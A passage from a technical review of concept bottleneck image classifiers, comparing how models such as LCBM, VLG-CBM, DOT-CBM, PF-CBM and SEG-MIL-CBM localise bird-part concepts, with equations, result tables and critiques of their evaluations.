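Saralajew and colleagues built a model that compares one learned vector per concept with every position and takes the maximum as the concept's score, much like a model with a single prototype per concept. They trained a linear classifier to predict the species from these scores alone. Its accuracy was 72% with a ResNet50 backbone and 43% with a backbone whose features each depended on a 33×33-pixel patch.

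Both versions took a maximum over positions, so this step did not keep information from the wider image out of the scores. This doesn't prove that any particular concept used the wrong part, and Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that changing the backbone may alter more than its receptive field. Their model also lacked the three alignment losses. They still conclude that such prototype designs encourage locality but don't guarantee it.

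Measuring the locality leakage of the full concept model, alongside its response to ordinary masks, would show how much the alignment losses help.

### Replication and later models

No independent group appears to have replicated the ablation. The paper's code page, *ProtoCBM* by hqhQAQ, initially had only a notice that the complete code was coming soon. Anyone reproducing the results should first check whether the page now includes the alignment losses and concept groups.

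In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) object that models like Huang and colleagues' don't show users a picture of each prototype. Without one, a user can see where a prototype matched but can't check what it stands for.

Their own model first divides an image into parts with a segmentation network. Each prototype has both a picture and a list of concept probabilities. For an image part $x_i$, the model calculates how strongly to select each prototype $j$, written $q(j \mid x_i)$, and averages the prototypes' concept probabilities $\pi_{j,c}$ accordingly:

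$$p(c \mid x_i) = \sum_j q(j \mid x_i)\, \pi_{j,c}.$$

To make sure a prototype contains nothing its picture doesn't show, the model turns the prototype into a picture, encodes that picture again, and uses only the re-encoded version to make predictions. Halfway through training, Colamonaco and colleagues also replace each picture with the closest real image part.

A user can then read the prototypes as a table and correct it. In a test on coloured digits, Colamonaco and colleagues trained the model with some wrong concept labels, which produced prototypes labelled with the wrong digit. Deleting these prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. A standard CBM can't be repaired as directly, but someone still has to notice the bad prototypes.

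When the model has separate image parts, it masks the rest of the image before predicting a part's concepts, so the masked pixels can affect that prediction only through the choice of mask. On CUB, however, Colamonaco and colleagues treat the whole photograph as one part. Their model roughly matches a standard CBM, with a balanced concept accuracy of 90.0% against 89.9% and a species accuracy of 63.4% against 63.6%. But each prototype is then a picture of a whole bird with a full list of concepts, so a photograph can get the label "grey forehead" because the bird as a whole resembles a grey-headed one. This is close to looking up concepts by species, which class-level labels encourage.

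Jeon and colleagues keep the comparison with individual image regions. They give each concept its own prototype and use pretrained vision-language models to guide that prototype towards the right region.

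## Learning concept locations from vision-language models

The prototype model of Huang and colleagues needs concept labels, which most image collections lack. Label-free CBMs use GPT-3 and CLIP instead. GPT-3 lists the most important features for recognising each class, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. CLIP converts each image and each concept name into vectors, and their cosine similarity serves as the label.

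That similarity is one number for the whole image. A photograph of a duck could score well on "webbed feet" even if its feet are under water, because CLIP associates ducks with webbed feet. The label-free CBM then trains a linear layer on pooled features to reproduce these numbers, so neither the labels nor the training loss indicates where a concept appears in the image.

Some of the proposed concepts have no expected region. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) reports "loud music" among the concepts of a label-free CBM. Others belong in the background, since one of the prompts asks for things seen around the class. A tester has to separate both kinds from the other concepts before testing whether the model uses the right part of the object.

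### One prototype for each concept

Jeon and colleagues built the Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model (LCBM) to learn concept locations from CLIP without human labels. For CUB, they asked GPT-4o for possible colours, patterns and shapes of twelve bird parts. They combined the answers into concepts such as "striped black head", then asked GPT-4o which concepts fit each species.

LCBM keeps the standard architecture, with average pooling followed by one linear layer for the concepts and another for the species. It uses prototypes only during training, whereas Huang and colleagues' model computes its concept scores from them. With the settings for CUB, training works as follows:

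1. Cut the photograph into 49 overlapping patches, each 56 pixels wide, to match the 7×7 cells of the feature map. CLIP scores every patch against every concept.
2. Give each concept one prototype, a learned vector of the same length as the feature vectors, and compute its cosine similarity to every cell.
3. In each cell, keep the seven concepts with the highest CLIP scores. Mix their prototypes, giving more weight to those that resemble the cell. Average the mixtures over all cells and predict the species from the result.
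4. In each cell, keep only the three of these seven concepts whose prototypes are most similar to the cell. This gives every concept a prototype map that is empty wherever the concept was dropped.
5. Compute how much each cell influences each concept score, and train the network to make this influence map match the prototype map.

The species prediction in step 3 is an auxiliary task for training the prototypes. Suppose CLIP wrongly puts "black wing" among the seven concepts for a patch that shows a black head. The "black wing" prototype is also trained on real wings in other patches, so it will probably resemble this cell less than the "black head" prototype does, and step 4 can drop the concept. But if CLIP leaves "black beak" out of the seven for the patch that shows the beak, no later step can add it back.

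The influence map $V_k$ for concept $k$ is a Grad-CAM map that keeps its negative values. For LCBM's linear concept predictor, this equals the exact split of the score by cell, without the bias. With $M_k$ for the prototype map, the localisation loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{local}} = \sum_k D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{softmax}(V_k)\,\big\|\,\text{softmax}(M_k)\big),$$

where the softmax turns each map into shares that add up to 1 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two sets of shares are. On CUB, the total loss is $\mathcal L_{\text{class}} + 0.5\,\mathcal L_{\text{local}} + 0.1\,\mathcal L_{\text{aux}}$.

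Adding the same amount to every cell doesn't change the softmax, so the localisation loss affects where a concept score comes from but not how high it is. The other two losses use only species labels, so whether "black beak" scores high in a photograph depends largely on whether a high score helps predict the species.

The target maps may also be quite flat. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so a cell with a similarity of 0.9 gets only 1.8 times the share of a cell with 0.3. Unless the code rescales the similarities, LCBM learns to spread a concept over all the cells that kept it, which would help explain why its active regions cover so much of the annotated boxes.

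### LCBM's location results

Jeon and colleagues drew Grad-CAM maps for LCBM, VLG-CBM and a label-free CBM. The table gives the inclusion rate for each, which is the percentage of concepts whose active region contained the annotated point.

| Model | Birds (CUB) | Other animals | Cars | Skin disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 65.3 | 56.9 | 38.3 | 86.6 |
| VLG-CBM | 53.8 | 54.8 | 20.9 | 64.8 |
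| LCBM | 72.4 | 82.4 | 71.6 | 84.6 |

The result on cars is the most convincing because IoU also rose, from 18.2% for the label-free CBM to 30.4% for LCBM. On birds, IoU rose only from 28.3% to 29.7% while box coverage rose from 37.6% to 51.2%, so larger active regions probably explain some of the gain in inclusion. On skin disease, where the map only has to cover the lesion, the label-free CBM did slightly better than LCBM.

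LCBM lost little accuracy as a result. It classified 75.2% of the bird photographs correctly, compared with 73.2% for the label-free CBM, 76.5% for VLG-CBM and 78.3% for an ordinary ResNet50.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Jeon and colleagues scored each model on its own most influential concepts, so the three models were not tested on the same ones. They chose LCBM's settings partly by the quality of its explanations but chose the other models' settings by accuracy alone. Their ablation varies the patch size and the number of concepts kept per cell but never removes the localisation loss. Only LCBM trains its whole backbone, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the prototypes.

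LCBM's lead doesn't seem to result from having GPT-4o decide which concepts were present. When Jeon and colleagues used CUB's human labels instead, inclusion was 75.8% for LCBM, 59.8% for the label-free CBM and 51.2% for VLG-CBM. LCBM's lead over the label-free CBM grew from 7 points to 16.

A more basic concern is that LCBM's training loss shapes the same Grad-CAM maps that the test evaluates. The test still has some value because, in this architecture, a change in the map reflects a real change in which cells produce the concept score. But each cell has a wide receptive field, and training the whole backbone could teach it to bring information about the rest of the bird into the beak's cell. The map would then peak on the beak even though the score depended little on the beak's pixels.

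The deletion results suggest that this problem remains. After deletion, LCBM's concept scores on CUB were still 79% of their original value, compared with 87% for the label-free CBM and 90% for VLG-CBM. LCBM's average score fell from about 85% to 68%, so in many photographs the model would still predict a black beak after the beak was removed. Even on skin disease, where deletion had the largest effect, 66% of the score remained.

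The percentages also depend on the scale of each model's scores, and only VLG-CBM learned its scores as probabilities. The label-free CBM's training loss doesn't depend on the scale of its scores, and LCBM has no concept labels to set that scale. Dividing each drop by the standard deviation of that concept's score across photographs would make the comparison fairer.

### What the prototypes learned

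Jeon and colleagues also checked whether the prototypes matched the right parts. For most concepts present in an image, the cell most similar to the concept's prototype lay inside the annotated box. In the reverse test, they took the cell at each annotated point and checked whether any of its ten most similar prototypes named that part. At least one did for 66.5% of points on birds, 70.2% on other animals and 84.0% on cars.

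The figure for birds is less impressive than it sounds, because ten prototypes picked at random would include the right part 58% of the time if the concepts were spread evenly over the twelve parts. Jeon and colleagues point out that a prototype such as "solid orange feather" can describe a wing correctly without counting as a match, which lowers the score. Even so, the test needs a random baseline computed from the actual list of concepts.

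Jeon and colleagues used a toy experiment to test whether prototypes can recover from wrong suggestions. They arranged four handwritten digits in a square and gave each digit three candidate prototypes, the correct one and two chosen at random. Training only on the classification task still matched most prototypes to the right digits. However, random mistakes are easier to handle than systematic ones. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that a post-hoc CBM coped well with randomly flipped labels but poorly with labels from CLIP, whose mistakes follow patterns. If CLIP regularly suggests "black beak" for black heads, the prototype could learn to represent the head.

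### Detector boxes in VLG-CBM

Srivastava and colleagues label concepts with an object detector, Grounding DINO, which draws boxes around the image regions that match a phrase such as "black beak" and gives each box a confidence score. For each training photograph, they search for the concepts that a language model listed for its class, discard boxes with a confidence below 0.15, and label a concept as present if any of its boxes remain. They then train a linear layer on a frozen backbone to predict these labels.

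The training labels record only whether a box exists, so most of the location information is lost. VLG-CBM uses the boxes' positions only for data augmentation, cropping some training images to a randomly chosen box and labeling each crop with that box's concept alone.

Srivastava and colleagues tested VLG-CBM's accuracy and how sensible its explanations look, but not concept location. With an average of five concepts per class, VLG-CBM classified 75.8% of CUB photographs correctly, compared with 53.5% for a label-free CBM. A concept layer with random weights reached 68.9%, so good accuracy even with few concepts is weak evidence that the concepts mean what their names suggest. On Waterbirds, which places CUB birds on new backgrounds, VLG-CBM and an ordinary classifier both scored 69.8%, which gives no evidence that training with boxes made the model less dependent on the background.

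Jeon and colleagues argue that VLG-CBM grounds its annotations but not its predictions. This explains why the boxes might not help, but it doesn't explain why VLG-CBM had lower inclusion than the label-free CBM on all four datasets. Both models had frozen backbones, so freezing can't explain the difference.

I suspect that the detector's labels are too close to class-level labels. The detector never searches for a concept that isn't on the list for the photograph's class, so that concept is automatically absent from every photograph of the class. For concepts that are on the list, Srivastava and colleagues compared the detector's output with CUB's annotations:

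| Minimum confidence | Share of detections that were correct | Share of present concepts detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 71.5% | 99.3% |
| 0.15 | 71.6% | 96.9% |
| 0.20 | 71.2% | 87.1% |

Raising the minimum confidence discarded many detections without making the rest more accurate. By a rough calculation from these averages, about 74% of the detections discarded when the minimum rose from 0.10 to 0.20 were correct, about the same share as among those that remained. The confidence is therefore almost useless for judging whether a concept is present. At the threshold VLG-CBM uses, the detector also misses very few of the concepts that are present, so a large part of each label may come from the class's list of concepts.

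A model can predict labels like these by recognising the species from any part of the bird. CLIP's scores vary more between photographs of the same species, which may lead the label-free CBM to rely more on visible details. Nobody has tested this explanation. One test would be to search every photograph for every concept and see whether VLG-CBM's inclusion improves.

The crops should work against this shortcut, since a crop of a wing counts as an example without a black beak. But a wing that fills the whole image can produce very different features from a wing on a complete bird, so the linear layer could learn to handle close-ups without changing how it treats ordinary photographs. Srivastava and colleagues found that accuracy was highest with a 20% chance of cropping and dropped from 75.8% to 72.3% when they always cropped. They did not measure how cropping affects location.

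A training loss could use the boxes more directly by penalising positive contributions to a concept's score from outside that concept's box. This would still need a backbone whose cells don't mix in too much of the surrounding image, and boxes that fit the parts. The detector test on CUB checked only whether concepts were present, not whether their boxes were correctly placed.

### Red circles in SALF-CBM

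*Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) uses a red circle to focus CLIP on a region without cropping the image, so the rest stays visible. Its model, SALF-CBM (spatially-aware and label-free CBM), places a circle with a radius of 32 pixels at each position of a 7×7 grid. CLIP compares each of the 49 marked images with every concept, which produces a grid of target scores for each concept.

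SALF-CBM applies one linear layer to every cell of a frozen backbone's feature map, producing a map for each concept, and pools each map into a concept score. If the pooling is an average, an ordinary linear predictor on pooled features can compute the same scores, because averaging and a linear layer give the same result in either order. SALF-CBM differs from that predictor in its training, which sets targets for individual cells.

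Those targets may not teach the model where a concept is, because the training loss never directly compares two positions in the same image. For each concept and grid position, the loss subtracts the average over all training images and compares how the predicted and target scores vary from image to image. Suppose CLIP gives "yellow beak" a higher score whenever the image contains a yellow beak, wherever the circle is. The model could then match its targets well with a map that is equally high everywhere. Sharing one linear layer across all positions makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

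Jeon and colleagues object that SALF-CBM can't determine which concept is most likely in a region. The normalisation may also be the reason for this, because the loss leaves the scores of different concepts on different scales. Benou and Riklin Raviv nevertheless let users select a region and see its strongest concepts. In one example, their model mistook a traffic light for a parking meter and had found mainly sign-related concepts in the lights. Increasing the map values for "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" in that region corrected the prediction.

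That correction shows that the concepts affect the class, but not that their location does. With average pooling, raising the same number of cells in the sky by the same amount would have had the same effect on the prediction.

For their main location test, Benou and Riklin Raviv trained a version of SALF-CBM whose concepts were the names of the ImageNet classes and compared its maps with the outlines of objects in 4,276 images. It labelled 76.9% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 73.0% for FullGrad, the best of six attribution methods. Its average IoU was also higher, at 58.3% against 55.8%, but FullGrad had better average precision, at 88.4% against 85.3%. These results show that SALF-CBM can separate a goose from its background, but the test didn't measure whether it can find the goose's beak, as a concept model for birds would need to do.

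### Optimal transport in DOT-CBM

Another way to locate concepts more accurately is to make them compete for image patches. *Discovering Fine-Grained Visual-Concept Relations by Disentangled Optimal Transport Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xie, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does this with a model called DOT-CBM. The model takes patch features from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, and text features for the concept names from CLIP. Unlike the other models in this section, DOT-CBM also trains on given concept labels, so CLIP is used to represent the concepts but not to determine which ones are present.

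Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to move fixed amounts from a set of sources to a set of destinations. Here the sources are patches and the destinations are concepts. With $d_{ij}$ for one minus the cosine similarity of patch $i$ and concept $j$, DOT-CBM looks for the amounts $q_{ij}$ that solve

$$\min_{Q \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} q_{ij}\, d_{ij} - \varepsilon H(Q) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_j q_{ij} = \theta_i, \quad \sum_i q_{ij} = \gamma_j.$$

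Patch $i$ must send a total of $\theta_i$, and concept $j$ must receive a total of $\gamma_j$. The entropy term $H(Q)$ spreads the amounts out a little and makes the problem quick to solve. The amounts that concept $j$ receives from each patch form its concept map.

An invented example shows why competition can help. Suppose two patches and two concepts have these costs:

| Patch | "Grey forehead" | "Striped wing" |
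|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Wing | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Taken separately, both concepts match the wing best. If each patch must send half of the total and each concept must receive half, the lowest-cost plan sends the head to "grey forehead" and the wing to "striped wing", with a cost of 0.55 compared with 0.80 for the reverse plan. Transport therefore places the forehead concept on the head, even though the wing was the closer match.

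The costs in the example would also fit a bird with a brown forehead, where the concept "grey forehead" is absent. The concept would still have to receive its half from somewhere, so a clear map isn't evidence that the concept is present.

Xie and colleagues set the two totals to discourage known shortcuts. Patches that stand out as foreground send more, and concepts that often occur with others receive less. Further losses push apart the features of different foreground patches and the features of different concepts.

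Xie and colleagues tested location by comparing a box around the strongest region of each map with a box around the annotated part. On CUB, DOT-CBM had a mean average precision of 53.5%, compared with 27.0% for a standard CBM and 45.2% for CoopCBM, the best earlier model. It also led by 7 to 9 points on three other datasets with annotated parts. But the older models' maps came from Grad-CAM, while DOT-CBM's came from its own transport plan. Maps from Grad-CAM++, a related method, did little or no better than chance on transformers in Huang and colleagues' benchmark, so part of DOT-CBM's lead may come from the difference in mapping methods.

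The ablation is better evidence because its versions share the same backbone and trainable layers. A version that replaced transport with a simple product of patch and concept features had an average IoU of 0.41 on CUB. Using transport raised it to 0.49, setting the totals raised it to 0.61, and adding the losses that separate the features raised it to 0.66. The paper lists another version with only those losses, but its class accuracies are identical to CoopCBM's on all four datasets, so it may not be a separate experiment.

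Telling DOT-CBM which patches belong to the foreground clearly reduced its reliance on the background. Xie and colleagues gave each bird species its own background colour in 80% of training images and weakened this link in the test images. DOT-CBM's class accuracy was 49.7% with the foreground information and 36.9% without it, below the 39.4% of LaBo, an older model based on CLIP. The foreground information helps the model separate a bird from its background, but it doesn't indicate which patches show the forehead and which show the belly.

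It is also unclear how closely DOT-CBM's scores follow its maps. The published formula for the concept probability is

$$\hat a_j = \sigma\big(1 - \min_i\, (q_{ij}\, d_{ij})\big).$$

The minimum can come from a patch that sends almost no mass to the concept, while the map peaks on a different patch. The formula also can't produce useful probabilities as written. With 100 equally weighted concepts, $q_{ij}$ is at most 0.01 and the cost is at most 2, so every probability would lie between 0.727 and 0.731. The code presumably computes the probabilities differently, and anyone testing DOT-CBM should find out how before interpreting its maps. An occlusion test would avoid the problem because it uses only the scores.

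Ramachandram (2026) raises a more general limitation in *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*. DOT-CBM learns its assignments, so any concept can in principle still use any patch.

### Errors in the pretrained models

A concept model that learns locations from CLIP or a detector can also learn their mistakes, particularly for small parts. A 56-pixel patch centred on a bird's beak may also contain its eye, forehead and throat, but a smaller patch gives CLIP less context. Jeon and colleagues believe 32-pixel patches were too small for CLIP to identify the part. Their results only partly support this, since the smaller patches lowered box coverage from 51.2% to 44.1% but hardly changed inclusion (71.7% against 72.4%). They acknowledge that LCBM inherits CLIP's biases and that CLIP isn't designed to identify detailed concepts.

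CLIP can also find the right part but get its attribute wrong. On Bader and colleagues' synthetic birds, the best CLIP-like model picked the changed attribute less than half the time. If CLIP recognises a blue jay and scores its yellow crown as blue, LCBM could learn to predict "blue crown" from the right place. Inclusion, IoU and deletion scores could all still be good, because they measure where the evidence is, not whether it fits the concept.

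*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole and Passerini, 2025) tested several models that learn concepts from vision-language models. It found that the vision-language models' labels differ considerably from expert annotations for some tasks. It also found that concept accuracy and the quality of the learned concepts are not strongly correlated, so checking the labels can't replace testing the trained model.

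In Jeon and colleagues' study, GPT-4o proposed the concepts, matched them to species and later judged which were present in the test images. If it wrongly associates a species with a black beak, the same error could enter both the list of concepts and the evaluation. Jeon and colleagues show that GPT-4o's judgements varied little when repeated, but a model can make the same mistake every time. This makes their check against CUB's human labels valuable, but they ran no such check for cars or skin disease.

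A small set of human annotations makes it possible to test the pretrained model before training a CBM on its output:

- On about 100 photographs with annotated parts, find the patch that CLIP scores highest for each concept and check whether it shows the right part. Compare the result with always choosing the central patch.
- Change only the part in the text, for example from "black beak" to "black tail". The highest-scoring patch should move.
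- Change only the attribute, for example from "black beak" to "yellow beak". The score at the beak should fall if the beak is black.
- Ask a person to label the concepts without seeing the model's answers, and report agreement separately for small parts.

If CLIP fails these checks for beaks but passes them for wings, the annotation budget is best spent on beaks.

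## Tying concepts to image segments and attended parts

LCBM and DOT-CBM learn which image regions to use for each concept, so either could still compute a "black beak" score from the wing. Other models choose a region first and compute the concept from it. Some crop the region from the photograph before a network processes it, while others select it in the feature map, where each position may already contain information about the whole bird.

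### A fixed table of concepts and parts

The part-factorized CBM (PF-CBM) of Ramachandram selects regions in the feature map. It has a fixed table that assigns "black wing" to the wing, "white throat" to the throat, and so on for twelve body parts. It processes a photograph as follows:

1. DINOv3, the successor to the DINOv2 network in DOT-CBM, turns the photograph into a 32×32 grid of patch features. Its weights stay frozen.
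2. A small network, the foreground gate, estimates the probability $g_n$ that patch $n$ shows the bird.
3. Each part has a query, a learned vector that scores every patch. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1.
4. The weighted average of the patch features gives one vector per part, called the part token.
5. Each concept predictor takes only the token that the table assigns to it.
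6. A linear layer predicts the species from the concept probabilities.

The score of patch $n$ for part $p$ is

$$S_{p,n} = \frac{q_p \cdot k_n}{\sqrt d} + \log(g_n + \varepsilon) - \frac{\lVert \phi_n - \mu_p \rVert^2}{2\sigma_p^2}.$$

Here $q_p$ is the part's query, $k_n$ is a linear projection of the patch's features, $d$ is the length of both vectors and $\phi_n$ is the patch's position. The constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the logarithm finite. The logarithm reduces the weight of a patch with $g_n = 0.01$ to about 1% of what it would otherwise be.

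The last term is a location prior that favours patches near $\mu_p$, where the part usually appears. Its width $\sigma_p$ starts at 5 patches, so a patch 10 patches from $\mu_p$ initially gets $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, of the weight it would have at $\mu_p$.

With $v_n$ for a second projection of the patch features and $r(c)$ for the part that the table gives for concept $c$, the token and the concept probability are

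$$t_p = \text{LayerNorm}\Big(\sum_n \text{softmax}_n(S_{p,n})\, v_n\Big), \qquad P(c) = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{w_c \cdot t_{r(c)} + b_c}{\tau_c}\right),$$

where $\tau_c$ is a learned constant that makes the probability more or less extreme.

PF-CBM uses all 312 CUB attributes. The 19 concepts for size and shape have their own query, which can attend to the whole bird. The table maps each of the others to a single part. These include the bird's primary colour, which Saralajew and colleagues left out of their location test because it has no single location.

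The model trains on the crowdworkers' labels for each photograph, with more weight on labels they were sure of. Another loss trains the foreground gate, using either the bird's bounding box or a rough outline that Ramachandram computes from DINOv3's features without annotation. When a part is visible, an alignment loss pulls the centre of its attention towards its keypoint. The first 10 epochs have no species loss. In the remaining 90, the gate, the attention and the concept predictors learn ten times more slowly than the species classifier. Without this precaution, the gate stopped separating bird from background as the classifier learned shortcuts.

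### How well the attention finds each part

Ramachandram counts a hit if the patch with the most attention lies within one patch of the keypoint. At most nine of the 1,024 patches qualify, so a randomly chosen patch would be a hit less than 1% of the time. The table compares versions trained without bounding boxes. Concept AUC is the chance, averaged over concepts, that a photograph with the concept scores higher than one without it. All results are percentages.

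| Location prior | Keypoint alignment | Hits | Concept AUC | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2.9 | 73.0 | 84.3 |
| Yes | No | 8.0 | 73.3 | 86.4 |
| No | Yes | 59.2 | 76.0 | 88.3 |
| Yes | Yes | 70.4 | 75.7 | 88.9 |

Alignment accounts for most of the improvement, though the prior adds 11 points once alignment is in place. Few annotations are needed. The hit rate was 52.8% with keypoints for only 27 training photographs, 60.1% with 54, and 65.6% with 269, compared with 70.4% for all 5,394. Automatically generated keypoints gave a hit rate of at most 21.4%, partly because some marked branches or fences.

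Ramachandram concludes that correct attention barely reduces accuracy, but the same results could also mean that the model doesn't need to attend to the right region to predict a concept well. Without alignment, the hit rate falls from 70.4% to 8.0%, while concept AUC falls by only 2.3 points. In one photograph, the attention for the tail and the belly drifted towards the head. If a tail predictor does almost as well with features from the wrong place, either those features also describe the tail or the model can guess the tail from the rest of the bird. The patch with the most attention doesn't show where the rest went, so some weight may still have fallen on the tail.

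Ramachandram argues that the queries need a prior because the concept loss is the same whichever query covers which part, so training can't match queries to parts. But the table already ties 40 concepts to the tail query. If that query attended to the beak, the model would have to predict tail shape from the beak's features, and the loss should rise. The queries don't find their parts from concept labels alone, which suggests that the loss hardly rises.

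Good attention doesn't prevent leakage either. Ramachandram also trained a sequential version, in which the species loss can't affect the concept scores. It had a slightly higher concept AUC than the joint version but lower species accuracy (77.1% against 89.0%). When he corrupted half the concepts at random, the sequential model's accuracy fell sharply while the joint model's barely changed. The joint model's concept scores therefore carry a lot of species information beyond the named concepts, even though its attention falls on the right parts more often (70.8% against 64.2%).

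### Matching parts to written descriptions

Pham, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PEEB*, use text in place of a concept table. Their model builds on OWL-ViT, a detector that finds objects from text prompts. For each of twelve part names, PEEB picks the patch whose features best match the name. It then compares those features, $e_p$, with GPT-4's description $d_{y,p}$ of the same part in each species $y$, and adds up the matches:

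$$\text{score}_y = \sum_{p=1}^{12} e_p \cdot d_{y,p}.$$

PEEB shows how well a bird's forehead fits each species' description, but it doesn't output a separate score for "grey forehead". A user can edit the descriptions without retraining the model. In one example, PEEB had no description of the eastern bluebird and misclassified a photograph of one as an indigo bunting. Pham and colleagues copied the bunting's description and changed the text for the throat and wings, and the model then classified the photograph correctly.

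PEEB learns its part boxes from a larger OWL-ViT, so nobody has to draw them. After training on about 290,000 bird photographs and then on CUB, it classified 88.8% of CUB photographs correctly.

To test whether the descriptions matter, Pham and colleagues swapped them at random between species. PEEB's accuracy, measured before training on CUB, fell from 64.3% to 0.9%. The accuracy of an earlier CLIP-based classifier, which also had the species names in its prompts, fell only from 53.8% to 52.9%. So PEEB depends on the text. But the test doesn't show that PEEB compares the forehead text with the forehead's pixels, because swapped descriptions would also cause a model whose twelve vectors each described the whole bird to misclassify birds. The box that PEEB draws around a part doesn't show this either, because it is a second prediction from the same vector and doesn't record which pixels influenced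 that vector.

### Features that describe more than their own patch

DINOv3 exchanges information between patches, so a wing patch's features may also contain information about the head by the time PF-CBM's attention selects that patch. PF-CBM's guarantee therefore applies only to tokens. Changing the beak token can't affect a wing concept, but changing the beak's pixels can, because that also changes the wing patches' features. Ramachandram did not mask pixels to measure the size of this effect.

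Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, tested the features directly. They averaged a network's features over one part of the bird, such as the head, and trained a linear layer to predict the attributes of every part from that average. Their part specificity measure is

$$\text{PS}_g = \text{mAP}_g(\text{matching parts}) - \text{mAP}_g(\text{other parts}),$$

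where $\text{mAP}_g$ is the mean average precision for the attributes of part $g$, a measure of how well the predictor ranks photographs with an attribute above those without it.

With DINOv3, the family of networks that PF-CBM uses, head features predicted wing attributes almost as well as wing features did, and vice versa. This could occur without leakage, because a bird's head can be informative about its wings. Aniraj and colleagues therefore repeated the test with early masking, in which the network processes each part without access to the others. The gap between the right and wrong parts grew substantially. Correlations between body parts are the same in both tests, so they can't explain the wider gap.

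Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested species classifiers that explain their decisions through parts or prototypes. They passed each highlighted region through the network by itself, so its features could not include information from the rest of the image. Accuracy on CUB fell by 33 points for two part-based models, by 40 and 48 points for ProtoPNet and ProtoPFormer, and by 82 points for ProtoViT. Part of the drop may come from giving the networks unfamiliar input, but retraining the last layers on isolated regions recovered only some of the loss.

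They also defined two measures that use altered photographs. Let $E_n$ be the evidence a model credits to region $n$ in the full photograph, $E_n^{\text{alone}}$ the evidence when only that region is left, and $E_n^{\text{hidden}}$ the evidence when only that region is missing:

$$\text{cross} = \frac{\sum_n |E_n - E_n^{\text{alone}}|}{\sum_n |E_n|}, \qquad \text{retained} = \frac{\sum_n |E_n^{\text{hidden}}|}{\sum_n |E_n|}.$$

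The cross measure is zero if a region's evidence comes only from its own pixels. For a typical existing model, 8–52% of the evidence changed when the other parts were removed. In the examples that Tomczyk and colleagues show, existing models still assigned a part 75–95% of its original evidence after a patch of average colour replaced it.

None of these classifiers predicts named concepts, but the measures would work on PF-CBM with little change. A tester could measure the evidence for "grey forehead" as its score on the image minus its score on a blank image, since concept scores include a constant. If the result is 2.0 on the full photograph and 1.8 with the forehead covered, 90% of the evidence remains, so the forehead's pixels contributed little.

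Both groups also built models that keep parts separate. Tomczyk and colleagues encode each part alone and add explicit terms for pairs of parts. Their model's explanations predicted the effect of removing a part with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for existing models. However, the parts in their model have no names.

The model of Aniraj and colleagues does predict attributes. It divides the bird into parts, lets the patches in each part exchange information only with one another, and calculates a score $s_{c,k}$ for attribute $c$ from each part $k$. The final score gives most weight to the parts with the highest scores:

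$$\hat y_c = \sum_k \frac{e^{s_{c,k}}}{\sum_{k'} e^{s_{c,k'}}}\, s_{c,k}.$$

This model could still predict "grey forehead" from a grey belly if the two usually occur together. But the belly would then receive most of the weight, so a user could spot the mistake. Combining this separation with PF-CBM's fixed table would prevent this mistake if the model found the forehead correctly.

### Cutting out segments first

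SEG-MIL-CBM, the model in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, also separates regions before encoding them. CLIP selects the concepts that best match the photograph (32 for CUB). Grounding DINO draws boxes for these concepts, and the Segment Anything Model (SAM) traces the object in each box. This produces up to 15 segments for a bird photograph, each an image with everything outside the segment masked out.

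The model treats the segments as a bag of instances, a set with one label for the whole and none for its members. It encodes each segment $i$ separately and calculates an activation $z_{i,k}$ for every concept $k$. It also learns an attention weight $\alpha_{i,y}$ for each segment and class $y$. Leaving out an optional correction for segment size, the class score is

$$\ell_y = b_y + \sum_i \alpha_{i,y} \sum_k w_{y,k}\, z_{i,k}.$$

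A user can look up exactly how much each concept in each segment added to the class score. If a segment has an attention weight of 0.6, a concept activation of 0.5 and a class weight of 2.0, that concept adds 0.6 × 0.5 × 2.0 = 0.6.

Pixels outside a segment can affect its concept activations only by influencing how SAM drew the segment. But a segment can cover up to half the photograph, enough to contain a whole bird, so the model could still predict "grey forehead" from the bird's belly.

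The concept names are also less reliable than the regions. On CUB, keeping only the highest-ranked segment preserved the model's prediction in 90.5% of photographs, compared with 68.2% for a random segment. Ranking segments by attention alone, without the concepts, gave the same 90.5%, so this result doesn't show whether the concepts are right. In a separate test that matched the model's concepts to CUB's attributes, annotators had marked only 26.3% of the model's top five attributes as present, compared with 9.7% for random attributes.

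The prototype-grounded model of Colamonaco and colleagues also masks the image first. It treated each CUB photograph as a single part, so its results on faces are more relevant here. For faces, they trained a segmenter to find the skin, hair, lips and nose, then gave each region concepts that a person could judge from that region alone. The model's balanced concept accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 81.3% for a standard CBM. Colamonaco and colleagues say that predicting concepts from a limited set of prototypes may reduce accuracy. Masking may also have contributed, because a standard CBM can use the whole face to guess whether someone is wearing lipstick. They did not test the two explanations separately.

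### Regions that only define the concepts

Prasse, Knab and colleagues (2024), in *DCBM*, use segments for a different purpose. They crop regions from the training images, convert the crops into CLIP vectors and group them into 2,048 clusters. The centre of each cluster, $c_j$, becomes a concept, which they name with the closest common English word. For a new image $x$, however, the concept score is

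$$a_j(x) = \frac{f(x) \cdot c_j}{\lVert c_j \rVert^2},$$

where $f(x)$ is the CLIP vector for the whole image. The segments determine what the concepts are but don't limit where the model gets its evidence. In one example, DCBM classified an ambulance correctly, but its second most important concept was a stethoscope, which wasn't in the photograph.

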